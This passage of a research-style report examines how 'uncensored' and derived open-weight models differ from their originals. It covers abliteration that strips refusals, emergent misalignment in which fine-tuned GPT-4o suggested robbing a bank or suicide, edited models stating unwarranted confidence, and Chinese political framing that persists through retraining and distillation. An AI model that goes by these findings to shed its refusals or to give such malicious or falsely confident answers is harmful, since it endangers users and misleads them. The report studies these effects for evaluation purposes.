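Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues tested whether the answers were accurate or useful. A model can comply with a request for malware by writing code that doesn't work, and the British government tests described earlier found that language models gave fraudsters little practical help. Laboratory tests also can't show who uses these models or whether the users endorse the change. A court translator might want a model that doesn't refuse to translate violent testimony, but not one that helps with scams. Sokhansanj suggests that people might need fully uncensored models less if they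 could adjust a model to their own or their community's values. He did not survey users, so this is a guess about why people choose them.

### Removing a behaviour or replacing values

An 80% compliance rate doesn't show whether the modifier changed the model's values. The modifier may have given the model different values, so that it now treats fraud as acceptable, or may have removed only its tendency to refuse and left its opinions, moral judgements and tone much as the original training made them. The model would answer unsafe requests in either case, so researchers have to ask it about something else to find out which happened.

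The answer depends partly on how the modifier worked. Lin and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning on harmful material, which aims to make a model better at producing more of it, from fine-tuning on otherwise ordinary data with refusals and moral commentary removed. The first kind can give a model a new character, as happened with GPT-4chan. Weight editing, often called "abliteration" when it is used to remove refusals, involves neither kind of fine-tuning. According to research cited in NPR's report, abliterated models now outnumber other uncensored models on Hugging Face. For these models, the evidence mostly favours the second reading, although the edits also have side effects.

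#### Moral judgement

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used published copies of OLMo-3 from many stages of training to see when different parts of the model's behaviour took shape. Internal patterns that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and post-training shifted them once but did not rebuild them. The pattern that controls refusal formed largely during post-training and had little connection with anything in the pretrained model.

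When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal pattern, the refusal rate in the test fell from 25% to zero, but the model's score for judging actions right or wrong barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). In a further experiment with 42 matched pairs of requests, about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral patterns. The model seemed to refuse when it detected signs of harm, without using most of what it had learned about morality.

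This is good evidence for the second reading, but the causal experiment covered only one fairly small model. In a less thorough comparison, refusals in a Llama model involved much broader moral content, so removing them might disturb more of its moral judgement. The result also complicates the idea that the developer's values survive. If moral judgement forms in pretraining, the surviving values may come more from the text the developer collected than from anything it deliberately taught.

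#### Political opinions

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested two original models and a version of each edited to remove refusals. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, had the models judge opposing statements about Taiwan's status and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The models did this in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). A score of +1 meant that a model consistently sided with Taiwan's constitutional position, and −1 meant that it consistently sided with Beijing's.

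One of the original models came from the American company Nvidia. Removing its refusals changed its scores by at most 0.06, while changing the script of the question had a far larger effect. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the unedited model gave "yes" a probability of 91% in Simplified characters and 6% for the same sentence in Traditional characters. Ko also searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. The model may have learned the association from similar text, though Ko did not trace it to Nvidia's training data. If it did, the opinion came from neither Nvidia nor the modifier, and it remained because nobody had tried to change it.

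The other original was a Qwen model. The edit removed all its refusals about 1989 and moved its scores 0.21 to 0.34 points towards Taiwan's position, so the edit was not politically neutral. The edited model still affirmed in all three versions that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Four sentences of standing instructions, which anyone running the model can add, raised its scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. On this subject, the person running the model had much more influence over its answers than the person who uncensored it.

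### Side effects of removing refusals

Removing refusals can change a model's behaviour on tasks that it never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave the same information to the original versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 and to versions edited to remove refusals, and had each predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week. Across 21,600 predictions, the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. The original models never refused to make a prediction, so the edits could not simply have released opinions that refusals were holding back. The difference also appeared in weeks when shares fell, so the rising market was not responsible.

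Fafuła also asked each model to criticise its own decision. Both edited models used fewer words of uncertainty than their originals. But when the models rated their confidence from 0 to 1, the edited Gemma's average was slightly lower than the original's, while the edited Qwen's was 0.11 higher. None of the models showed any skill at prediction, so the edited Qwen expressed more confidence without being more accurate. This is a problem for honesty as well as for investment, and the modifier probably did not intend it.

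As Fafuła acknowledges, the extra optimism may be part of a more general tendency to agree. Ko's results are compatible with this, since the edited Nvidia model answered "yes" more often to statements on both sides of the Taiwan dispute. But the link between refusal and agreeableness can't be very strong. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained models to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with users regardless of what they say. In one model, sycophancy fell by 43% and refusals also fell, by 7%. In another, sycophancy fell by 53.5% and refusals rose by only 1.7%. This experiment changed agreeableness and measured refusal, so it does not rule out that changing refusal affects agreeableness.

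One modifier made both of the edited models Fafuła tested, and the test used a single task in Polish, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or uses. The study also showed that a model's behaviour can easily change for reasons other than the edit. The edited Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. Fafuła discovered this, discarded the results and reran the model with the correct file. Someone who downloaded the same model for everyday use would probably not have checked.

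Suppressing a model's refusals usually has little effect on its abilities. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), it changed six models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about two percentage points at most. However, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) recorded a fall of almost 19 points in one model's score on school mathematics.

### When a model learns bad behaviour

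*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that compared models that had learned from bad examples with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version was given 44 prompts designed to bring out malicious, illegal or unethical answers, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% for such answers, which were confined to a few areas but included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

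When the researchers then fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, it began giving malicious or unethical answers on many unrelated subjects. GPT-4o with its safety training intact deteriorated about as much. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

GPT-4o is a closed model, and OpenAI left the refusals out during training instead of removing them later, so the experiment is only an analogy for published uncensored models. But it suggests that what a modifier teaches a model can affect its values far more than the absence of refusals does. On Hugging Face, the label "uncensored" covers both models that have only lost their refusals and models trained on toxic material, and both kinds could easily have the same compliance rate.

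## Audits of models derived from Chinese ones

Auditors can more easily tell whether a developer's values survived modification when those values are on record and the modifier wanted to remove them. Models derived from Chinese ones often meet both conditions. The Chinese government publishes rules on the political content that AI services may produce, so auditors know what to look for. Companies in Japan and the United States have built on Chinese models because the models are capable, cheap and free to modify, and these companies had no obvious reason to pass on Beijing's view of Taiwan. Hobbyists also use them, and about half of new uncensored repositories start from a Chinese model.

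The derivatives are an imperfect natural experiment, because nobody assigned base models or training methods at random, companies disclose little about their training, and auditors have asked different questions in different languages. Some audits found almost no trace of the original constraints, while others found stock phrases from Chinese state media.

### What Chinese rules require

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, requires AI services to adhere to "socialist core values". They must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image, encourages secession or undermines national unity. The article also prohibits violent and obscene content and the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, which Western developers also try to prevent.

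*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the tests in the Basic Safety Requirements, which a Chinese national standards committee published in February 2024. Alibaba and other developers helped draft them. A developer must assemble at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model is then tested on at least 300 questions from each set, and must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden ones and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The forbidden questions concern only socialist core values and discrimination, which suggests that regulators are strictest on these subjects. Developers must also keep material that China censors or blocks, including Wikipedia, out of their training data.

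According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, a national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't bind someone who runs Qwen in Osaka. A company can also meet them partly with filters on its own servers, which don't carry over to derivatives because a derivative inherits only what is in the weights.

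There is some evidence that Alibaba introduced political constraints during post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment that adjusted the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 until its internal activity matched the post-trained version's on harmless text. The two still diverged sharply on political subjects that are sensitive in China. The same procedure produced no such divergence in a pair of Llama 2 models. The experiment measured the models' internal activity, not their answers.

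### Refusals in four Japanese derivatives

By the end of July 2025, six Japanese companies had released at least 19 open-weight models built on Qwen or DeepSeek. Qwen appealed to them because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use. Ito and Takaguchi tested four of the Qwen derivatives, whose names they withheld, along with 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models.

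The researchers asked each model 300 questions in Simplified Chinese, taken from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers prepare for the official tests. A hundred questions concerned overthrowing the government, a hundred harm to national security or the national image, and a hundred splitting the nation. They then searched the answers for set phrases, counting phrases such as "I cannot answer" as refusals and ones such as "As an AI language model" as reservations.

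The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations in 40.7% of their answers on average, the Japanese derivatives in 11.7% and the Llama models in 5.8%. Scores varied widely within each group, so these averages alone don't show that Japanese retraining removed most, but not all, of the constraint. The four derivatives scored 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%. Llama 2 13B scored 21.3%, more than three of the four derivatives, while the other three Llama models averaged about 0.5%. Baichuan 7B scored 0%, although its Chinese developer helped to draft the Basic Safety Requirements.

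The average for all Chinese models is also the wrong baseline, because all four derivatives came from Qwen. The nine Qwen models in the test averaged 54%, so the derivatives had changed more than a comparison with the overall average suggests. Nobody can compare each derivative with its own base model, because the derivatives' names were withheld.

Llama 2 13B's score shows why a keyword count can't separate political censorship from ordinary caution. Many of the political questions also ask for help with manipulation. One asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to build support for Uyghur independence. A model trained to avoid disinformation might refuse that request whatever it had learned about Xinjiang. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in another public collection, which has 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's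 o3-mini-high, an American model, declined about 83% of them.

A keyword count can also miss political content. Asked the question about Uyghur independence, one derivative condemned the movement as illegal, violent and destructive. Another, asked about Taiwan, called the island an inseparable part of China. Neither reply contains an apology or a refusal, so the method counts both as ordinary answers. These replies are better evidence of inheritance than the 11.7% average, because a Japanese company is unlikely to have taught its model to give them.

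Ito and Takaguchi read the answers of the two derivatives that scored 0% and confirmed that much of the political content was gone, but they could not identify the cause. All four derivatives had received further pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain the difference. The companies may have started from different versions of Qwen. If Alibaba added most of the political constraints in post-training, a company that started from the version that had only been pretrained would have had less to remove.

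Later researchers designed questions that separate the two kinds of refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs each question about China with a question of the same form about somewhere else. For example, it matches the Tiananmen crackdown with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. In 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart.

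*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with requests about 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and with requests about harmless political claims. Ten of 19 models complied almost as often for the critical claims as for the harmless ones, with a gap of less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 complied more often for the critical claims (83%) than for the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals reflected a general caution about politics. But political censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese developers.

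### DeepSeek's R1 and the official line

DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, in January 2025. Users soon noticed that it avoided certain political questions even when they ran it on their own computers. Naseh and colleagues set out to collect prompts that R1 censored and American models did not.

The researchers started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but been archived by the news organisation China Digital Times, and drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects from them. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these subjects, and the researchers searched large collections of Reddit and Twitter posts for questions people had asked. They discarded every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. They put the rest to R1 and kept those it censored, which left about 10,030 prompts, roughly 90% of them from Reddit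 and Twitter.

R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3% of cases, it skipped its usual visible reasoning and gave a stock positive statement about China. For instance, when asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that complete reunification would surely follow. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of these responses. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers had it summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, so a business that used it only for such tasks might never notice the censorship.

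Naseh and colleagues put the same prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and it clearly refused only 13 of them. R1 clearly refused about 270. R1's overall censorship rate is not a fair comparison, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored. That makes its rate 100%, and almost any other model will do better. Even DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, gave censored answers to only 13.4% of the prompts. QwQ's count may also leave out answers that repeated the official line without refusing.

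Alibaba may also do more of its filtering outside the model's weights. The official web version of QwQ was much stricter than the downloaded model, but the researchers could not see how its extra controls worked.

### Perplexity's attempt to retrain R1

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. The number refers to the year of the Declaration of Independence. Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages for the retraining.

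In the description published with *R1 1776*, Perplexity reports testing the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company concluded that the model was fully uncensored and as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. But Perplexity chose both the subjects for retraining and the test questions, so a good score mainly shows that it fixed the problems it had looked for.

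An independent test in English partly supports the company. R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected. But they also compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. One AI judge considered the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. The judges only chose the better of two answers, so these figures don't show how many errors either model made. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had signed but not written.

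The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, tested the free version of R1 1776 soon after its release and found a bigger problem in its Chinese answers, which had hardly changed from R1's. They still described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and attributed criticism of China's conduct in Xinjiang to ideological bias. In English, the model handled most disputed subjects with more nuance than R1. The group quoted examples but did not report a rate, so it isn't clear how often the model gave such answers in Chinese. The finding is still surprising, since Perplexity had used several languages in both the retraining and its own test.

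Some companies that redistribute Chinese models do not try to change them. The China Media Project also tested a version of R1 that the American chipmaker Nvidia offered to businesses and found no evidence of retraining. In its product information, Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility and left adaptation to the developers who used the model. If those developers did nothing either, DeepSeek's choices would reach users unchanged.

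Removing a model's refusals is no substitute for retraining it on the facts. Soon after R1 appeared, modifiers published versions with the refusals removed, believing this would also remove the Chinese state's influence. *Guided Intelligence*, a later report by Colville, Yang and colleagues from the same research group, says tests showed that official framing remained in the answers. This agrees with Ko's results on Taiwan for the edited Qwen model.

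### The language of the question

Other models' answers also depend on language, as R1 1776's do. CEIAS asked four original Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, in English and then in Mandarin, and treated Taiwan separately. The questions ranged from national cuisine to human rights. CEIAS used an AI judge to record how often material about China displaced material about the country in question. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, for example, the Kimi model soon began discussing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

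On the ten most sensitive topics, such displacement occurred in 24% of the English answers and 59% of the Mandarin ones. The rate for Zhipu's GLM-5 was 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was about 14% in both. CEIAS asked each question once and reached the models through a marketplace whose providers may add their own instructions, so the figures describe what a customer might see, not necessarily how the weights behave on their own.

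Part of the language effect does not depend on who developed the model. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight and Yang (2026) showed in *Nature* that state-coordinated media can influence AI systems that the state does not regulate, because developers train on text from the web. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that about 1.6% of the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in one widely used collection match state-coordinated media. The share is far higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions.

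The official line in R1 1776's Chinese answers could come from DeepSeek's deliberate training, from the Chinese text in the model's pretraining data, or from both. To separate these causes, an auditor would have to ask a comparable Western model the same questions in Chinese, which the China Media Project did not do. But the pretraining text is unlikely to explain everything, because if it did, Qwen 3.5's answers would probably have changed with the language too.

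English isn't always the more open language, either. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censored 99.6% of their translated prompts in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. These rates can't be compared fairly with the 100% for English, because the researchers had selected the prompts based on how R1 responded to them in English.

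Small changes in wording can have the same effect as a change of language. Colville and colleagues tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen2.5 with support from Japan's economy ministry. When they referred to the disputed Senkaku islands by their Japanese name, the model described them as occupied by Japan. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it described them as Chinese territory since ancient times. In reply to one question about Xinjiang, the model described itself as developed by Alibaba Cloud and inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

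They also tested NurAI, an assistant for Muslim users that its Malaysian makers built on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. NurAI appeared to fall back on DeepSeek's original training when asked certain sensitive questions in Chinese or with a typing error. A company that tested a derivative in its own language, with carefully typed questions, could therefore miss much of what the model had inherited. The testers asked each question only three times and were looking for propaganda, so the examples don't show how common such answers are.

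### Chinese weights and Chinese outputs

A model can be derived from a Chinese one by starting from its weights, as R1 1776 and Abeja's model were, or by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. Some models do both.

DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples associated with R1. Four started from Qwen models and two from Llama. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to all six, and each model gave censored answers to between 15 and 30 of them (0.15% to 0.30%). Most of these concerned Tiananmen. The researchers think the training examples may have included a few censored answers.

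To see whether distillation could pass on more, the researchers added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added answers, the student censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and with only ten it censored 82%. Some of the censorship also spread to other political subjects. The student's mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the change. A teacher's outputs can therefore pass on political constraints even if they include only a few examples of them.

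In January 2025, the Californian company Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a Chinese Qwen model that it had trained on outputs from another Chinese model, R1. When the China Media Project asked it about Taiwan in Chinese and English, it mentioned differing views in both languages and then stated that Taiwan was an integral part of China. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-weight distillation was also a Qwen model trained on outputs from R1, yet it censored only 0.30% of the prompts in *R1dacted*.

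The difference may come from the training examples, but the audits also measured different things. Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and template answers, while the China Media Project looked for official claims anywhere in an answer, even one that began by recommending an open mind. Neither tested the other's model, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

A newer experiment used a student model with no Chinese weights. CTGT, a San Francisco company that customises models for finance and other regulated industries, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the results in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a July 2026 post on the forum Hacker News. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one about China and a similar one about another country. One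 pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of 96 human scores.

The teacher's answers about China were much more evasive or distorted than its answers about other countries, with a gap of 45 points. Gorlla reported that every student's gap stayed within one point of its base model's. *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a summary by the security company Penligent, gives slightly different figures, with a gap of 0.43 points for the base model and −1.39 for the student that DeepSeek taught. The gap therefore moved nearly two points away from the teacher's behaviour. A second student, which learned from its own hints instead of DeepSeek's, had a gap of 0.26.

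This is good evidence that DeepSeek's censorship did not pass to one American model through finance training. The training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects, so the student model could not copy a censored answer. According to Penligent, DeepSeek supplied only short hints where the student had gone wrong, and the student wrote the rest. Censorship could have spread only through hidden patterns in DeepSeek's text. Some readers on Hacker News said the negative result was obvious. Gorlla replied that he had expected it too, but that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one and needed data on the risk.

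Semafor, a news site that had early access to the research, noted that CTGT tested only one pairing of models, did not examine general safety refusals and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest, because it sells distilled models to companies that worry about inherited censorship, although those models do not use Chinese ones. The company published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result. Despite its caveats, Semafor went too far in presenting the study as undercutting official concern about Chinese open-weight models as a source of political influence, because many derivatives start from Chinese weights and the one CTGT tested did not.

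| Derivative | Starting weights | What the auditors looked for | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Japanese models (Ito and Takaguchi) | Qwen | Refusals and reservations, in Chinese | 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7% |
| R1 1776 (Naseh and colleagues) | DeepSeek R1 | Refusals and template answers, in English | None in 10,030 |
| R1 1776 (China Media Project) | DeepSeek R1 | Official framing, in both languages | Reduced in English, largely unchanged in Chinese |
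| DeepSeek's six distillations (Naseh and colleagues) | Qwen or Llama | Refusals and template answers, in English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B (China Media Project) | Qwen | Official framing, in both languages | Present on Taiwan |
| CTGT's finance model (Gorlla) | gpt-oss | Evasion and distortion, in matched pairs | No significant transfer |

The audits contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Refusals and template answers often disappeared, even from models with Chinese weights. Official Chinese framing lasted longer, especially in languages or phrasings that whoever modified the model may not have checked. The clearest examples come from models that started with Chinese weights, which already reflected the developer's political training and what the model had learned from Chinese text. Models with American weights start without that political training and seem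 to acquire the constraints mainly if their teacher model's examples contain them.

A small result in the opposite direction fits this account. According to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a Qwen model trained to identify itself as Claude did so, but it did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China.

The audits have not yet covered a Chinese teacher model and a student that has closely related Chinese weights and was trained only on material unrelated to politics. Experiments with other traits suggest that hidden transfer is most likely when teacher and student start from the same weights. Gorlla said CTGT planned to test a Qwen student next.

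## Experiments on which values survive retraining

Audits of released models can show that a derivative repeats its base model's position on Taiwan, but they rarely reveal which stage of training produced the answer. Experimenters can learn more by retraining different models in the same way, or by retraining copies of one model on different data. Their results suggest that a base model's leanings often survive retraining on other subjects, while retraining aimed at a particular opinion usually changes it. Both patterns have exceptions, and most of the experiments used small models.

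### The pull towards the base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, deliberately keeps a model close to its base. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each answer. If training maximised only this score, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer, a collapse that Korbak and Perez (2022) analyse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like the base model's.

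For a given prompt, let p_base(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, p(y) the retrained model's probability, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise the average, over the retrained model's own answers, of

r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p_base(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution:

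p(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity above equals β × log Z minus β times the divergence between p and the solution. Training can't change Z, so the quantity is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when p matches the solution exactly.

Suppose a base model chooses answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward for B is higher by 1. The odds of B over A then grow by a factor of exp(1/β).

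| β | Growth in the odds of B | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 times | 14% | 86% |

At β = 0.5 the retrained model still prefers A, although the reward favours B. It switches to B only when β falls below about 0.46, because the factor then exceeds 9.

Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as new evidence. Without evidence on a question, the starting belief doesn't change. If someone modifies the model using preference data that covers politeness and coding and rewards A and B equally, the odds stay at 90 to 10.

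People who modify a model with direct preference optimization choose how strongly to penalize it for drifting from the model they started with. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that weakening this penalty generally improved two models' scores on an instruction-following test, up to a point. People who tune models for such tests therefore have a reason to allow more drift.

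The formula does not describe supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward or penalty and keeps a model near its base only if the modifier trains lightly. It also does not cover further pretraining, merging, weight editing or distillation on a teacher's text, so it leaves out many of the derivatives on Hugging Face. Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but in a real network every prompt passes through the same weights, so training on one subject can change answers about another.

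### Reward models have leanings too

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model, which has leanings of its own, even though the reward in the formula is supposed to represent what people want, independently of the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

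The researchers classified the answers using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values. Agency covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "capability", while communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had examined two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" first, and the one built on Gemma ranked variations of "Love" first.

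The same contrast appeared in the underlying Llama and Gemma models, including versions that had only been pretrained. It also appeared in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and it generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and data for both. One dataset, Skywork, contained about 77,000 human or AI preferences between answers. They also took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, Unified Feedback. On Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. The choice of dataset made little difference to the gap between the final models, but more data made it smaller, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences.

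Even that may not be enough for other models or methods. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two families after training on 100,000 preferences. A Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model from another group differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000, possibly because their training included a term that protected the base model's abilities.

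The experiment covered only one-word answers on two dimensions of value, and it measured reward models' scores, not the conversation of chatbots trained with them. Even so, a modifier who weakens the penalty to escape the base model's leanings may bring them back through the reward model.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that values can persist without any penalty because of what they call elasticity, a model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour during further training.

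Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A huge pretraining dataset and a much smaller set of examples used for alignment (training in the behaviour the developer wants) share the model's limited capacity. Ji and colleagues prove that when someone adds a small third dataset, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the soft spring does nearly all the stretching.

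The proof assumes that the data has a particular statistical shape and that the model learned all three datasets together. In practice, people who modify a model train it on their own data last, which probably gives that data more influence than its size implies. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which behaviour will weaken first than how much it will weaken.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One was that, if models resist alignment, moving a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning should be easier than moving it forward. They saved copies of three Llama models at three stages and trained each copy to imitate another. Moving backward produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

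They also predicted that more heavily aligned models would rebound faster. They fine-tuned small models on safe conversations or positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest had only 7 billion weights. This is weaker evidence for elasticity, because training on unsafe examples would make almost any model less safe. The shape of the decline does support the theory. It was steep at first and then levelled off, as it should if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. A second round of training on unrelated text would have been a cleaner test.

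*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples cause more reversion than others, chiefly those that differ most from what the aligned model would have said.

Elasticity would explain why uncensoring a model easily removes its refusals, which developers teach with comparatively few examples, but hardly changes its political opinions. It would also make the values a modifier adds fragile. If someone fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples of a minority community's views, the next person to modify it could accidentally undo much of that work.

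### Retraining aimed at opinions

The best evidence on deliberate change comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built training sets that mixed the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then retrained models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and counted how often each model's answers matched each group's majority.

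The models amplified the imbalance in their training data. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the model gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. It also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on questions that the training had not covered. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering amplified the imbalance much less. Someone who modifies a model using slightly lopsided data could therefore make it much more one-sided than the data without realising it.

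#### Removing an existing preference

Liu and colleagues next tried to bring partisan models back to an even split. They started with 11 versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and compared supervised fine-tuning with two other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

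Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 models to an even split. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. With GRPO, some models could not reach an even split with any mixture.

The penalty formula explains the DPO result, since DPO is designed to reach the same solution. A balanced set of comparisons favours neither answer, so the two rewards are equal and the earlier odds remain. GRPO may have failed for a different reason. It learns from differences among the model's own answers, and there are none when the model gives the same answer every time.

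Someone modifying a model might therefore collect opinions evenly from both parties, apply DPO and sincerely describe the result as balanced, even though the model still has the partisanship it started with.

Two models with the same opinions can also differ in how easily further training changes those opinions. Some of Liu and colleagues' models had switched from one party's answers to the other's during training, while others had kept the same leaning. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds on opposing answers. Among models with two stages of training, about 36% of answers flipped in those that had switched, compared with about 23% in those that hadn't. Among those with three stages, the figures were roughly 73% and 27%. A survey of a derivative's current opinions would not show how easily another modification could reverse them.

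#### Changing the text a model learns from

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues changed a model's opinions without giving it questions and answers. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B on three kinds of Chinese-language documents: news scripted by the Chinese government, other news from state-controlled outlets on the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web text. After each round, they applied ordinary post-training in English.

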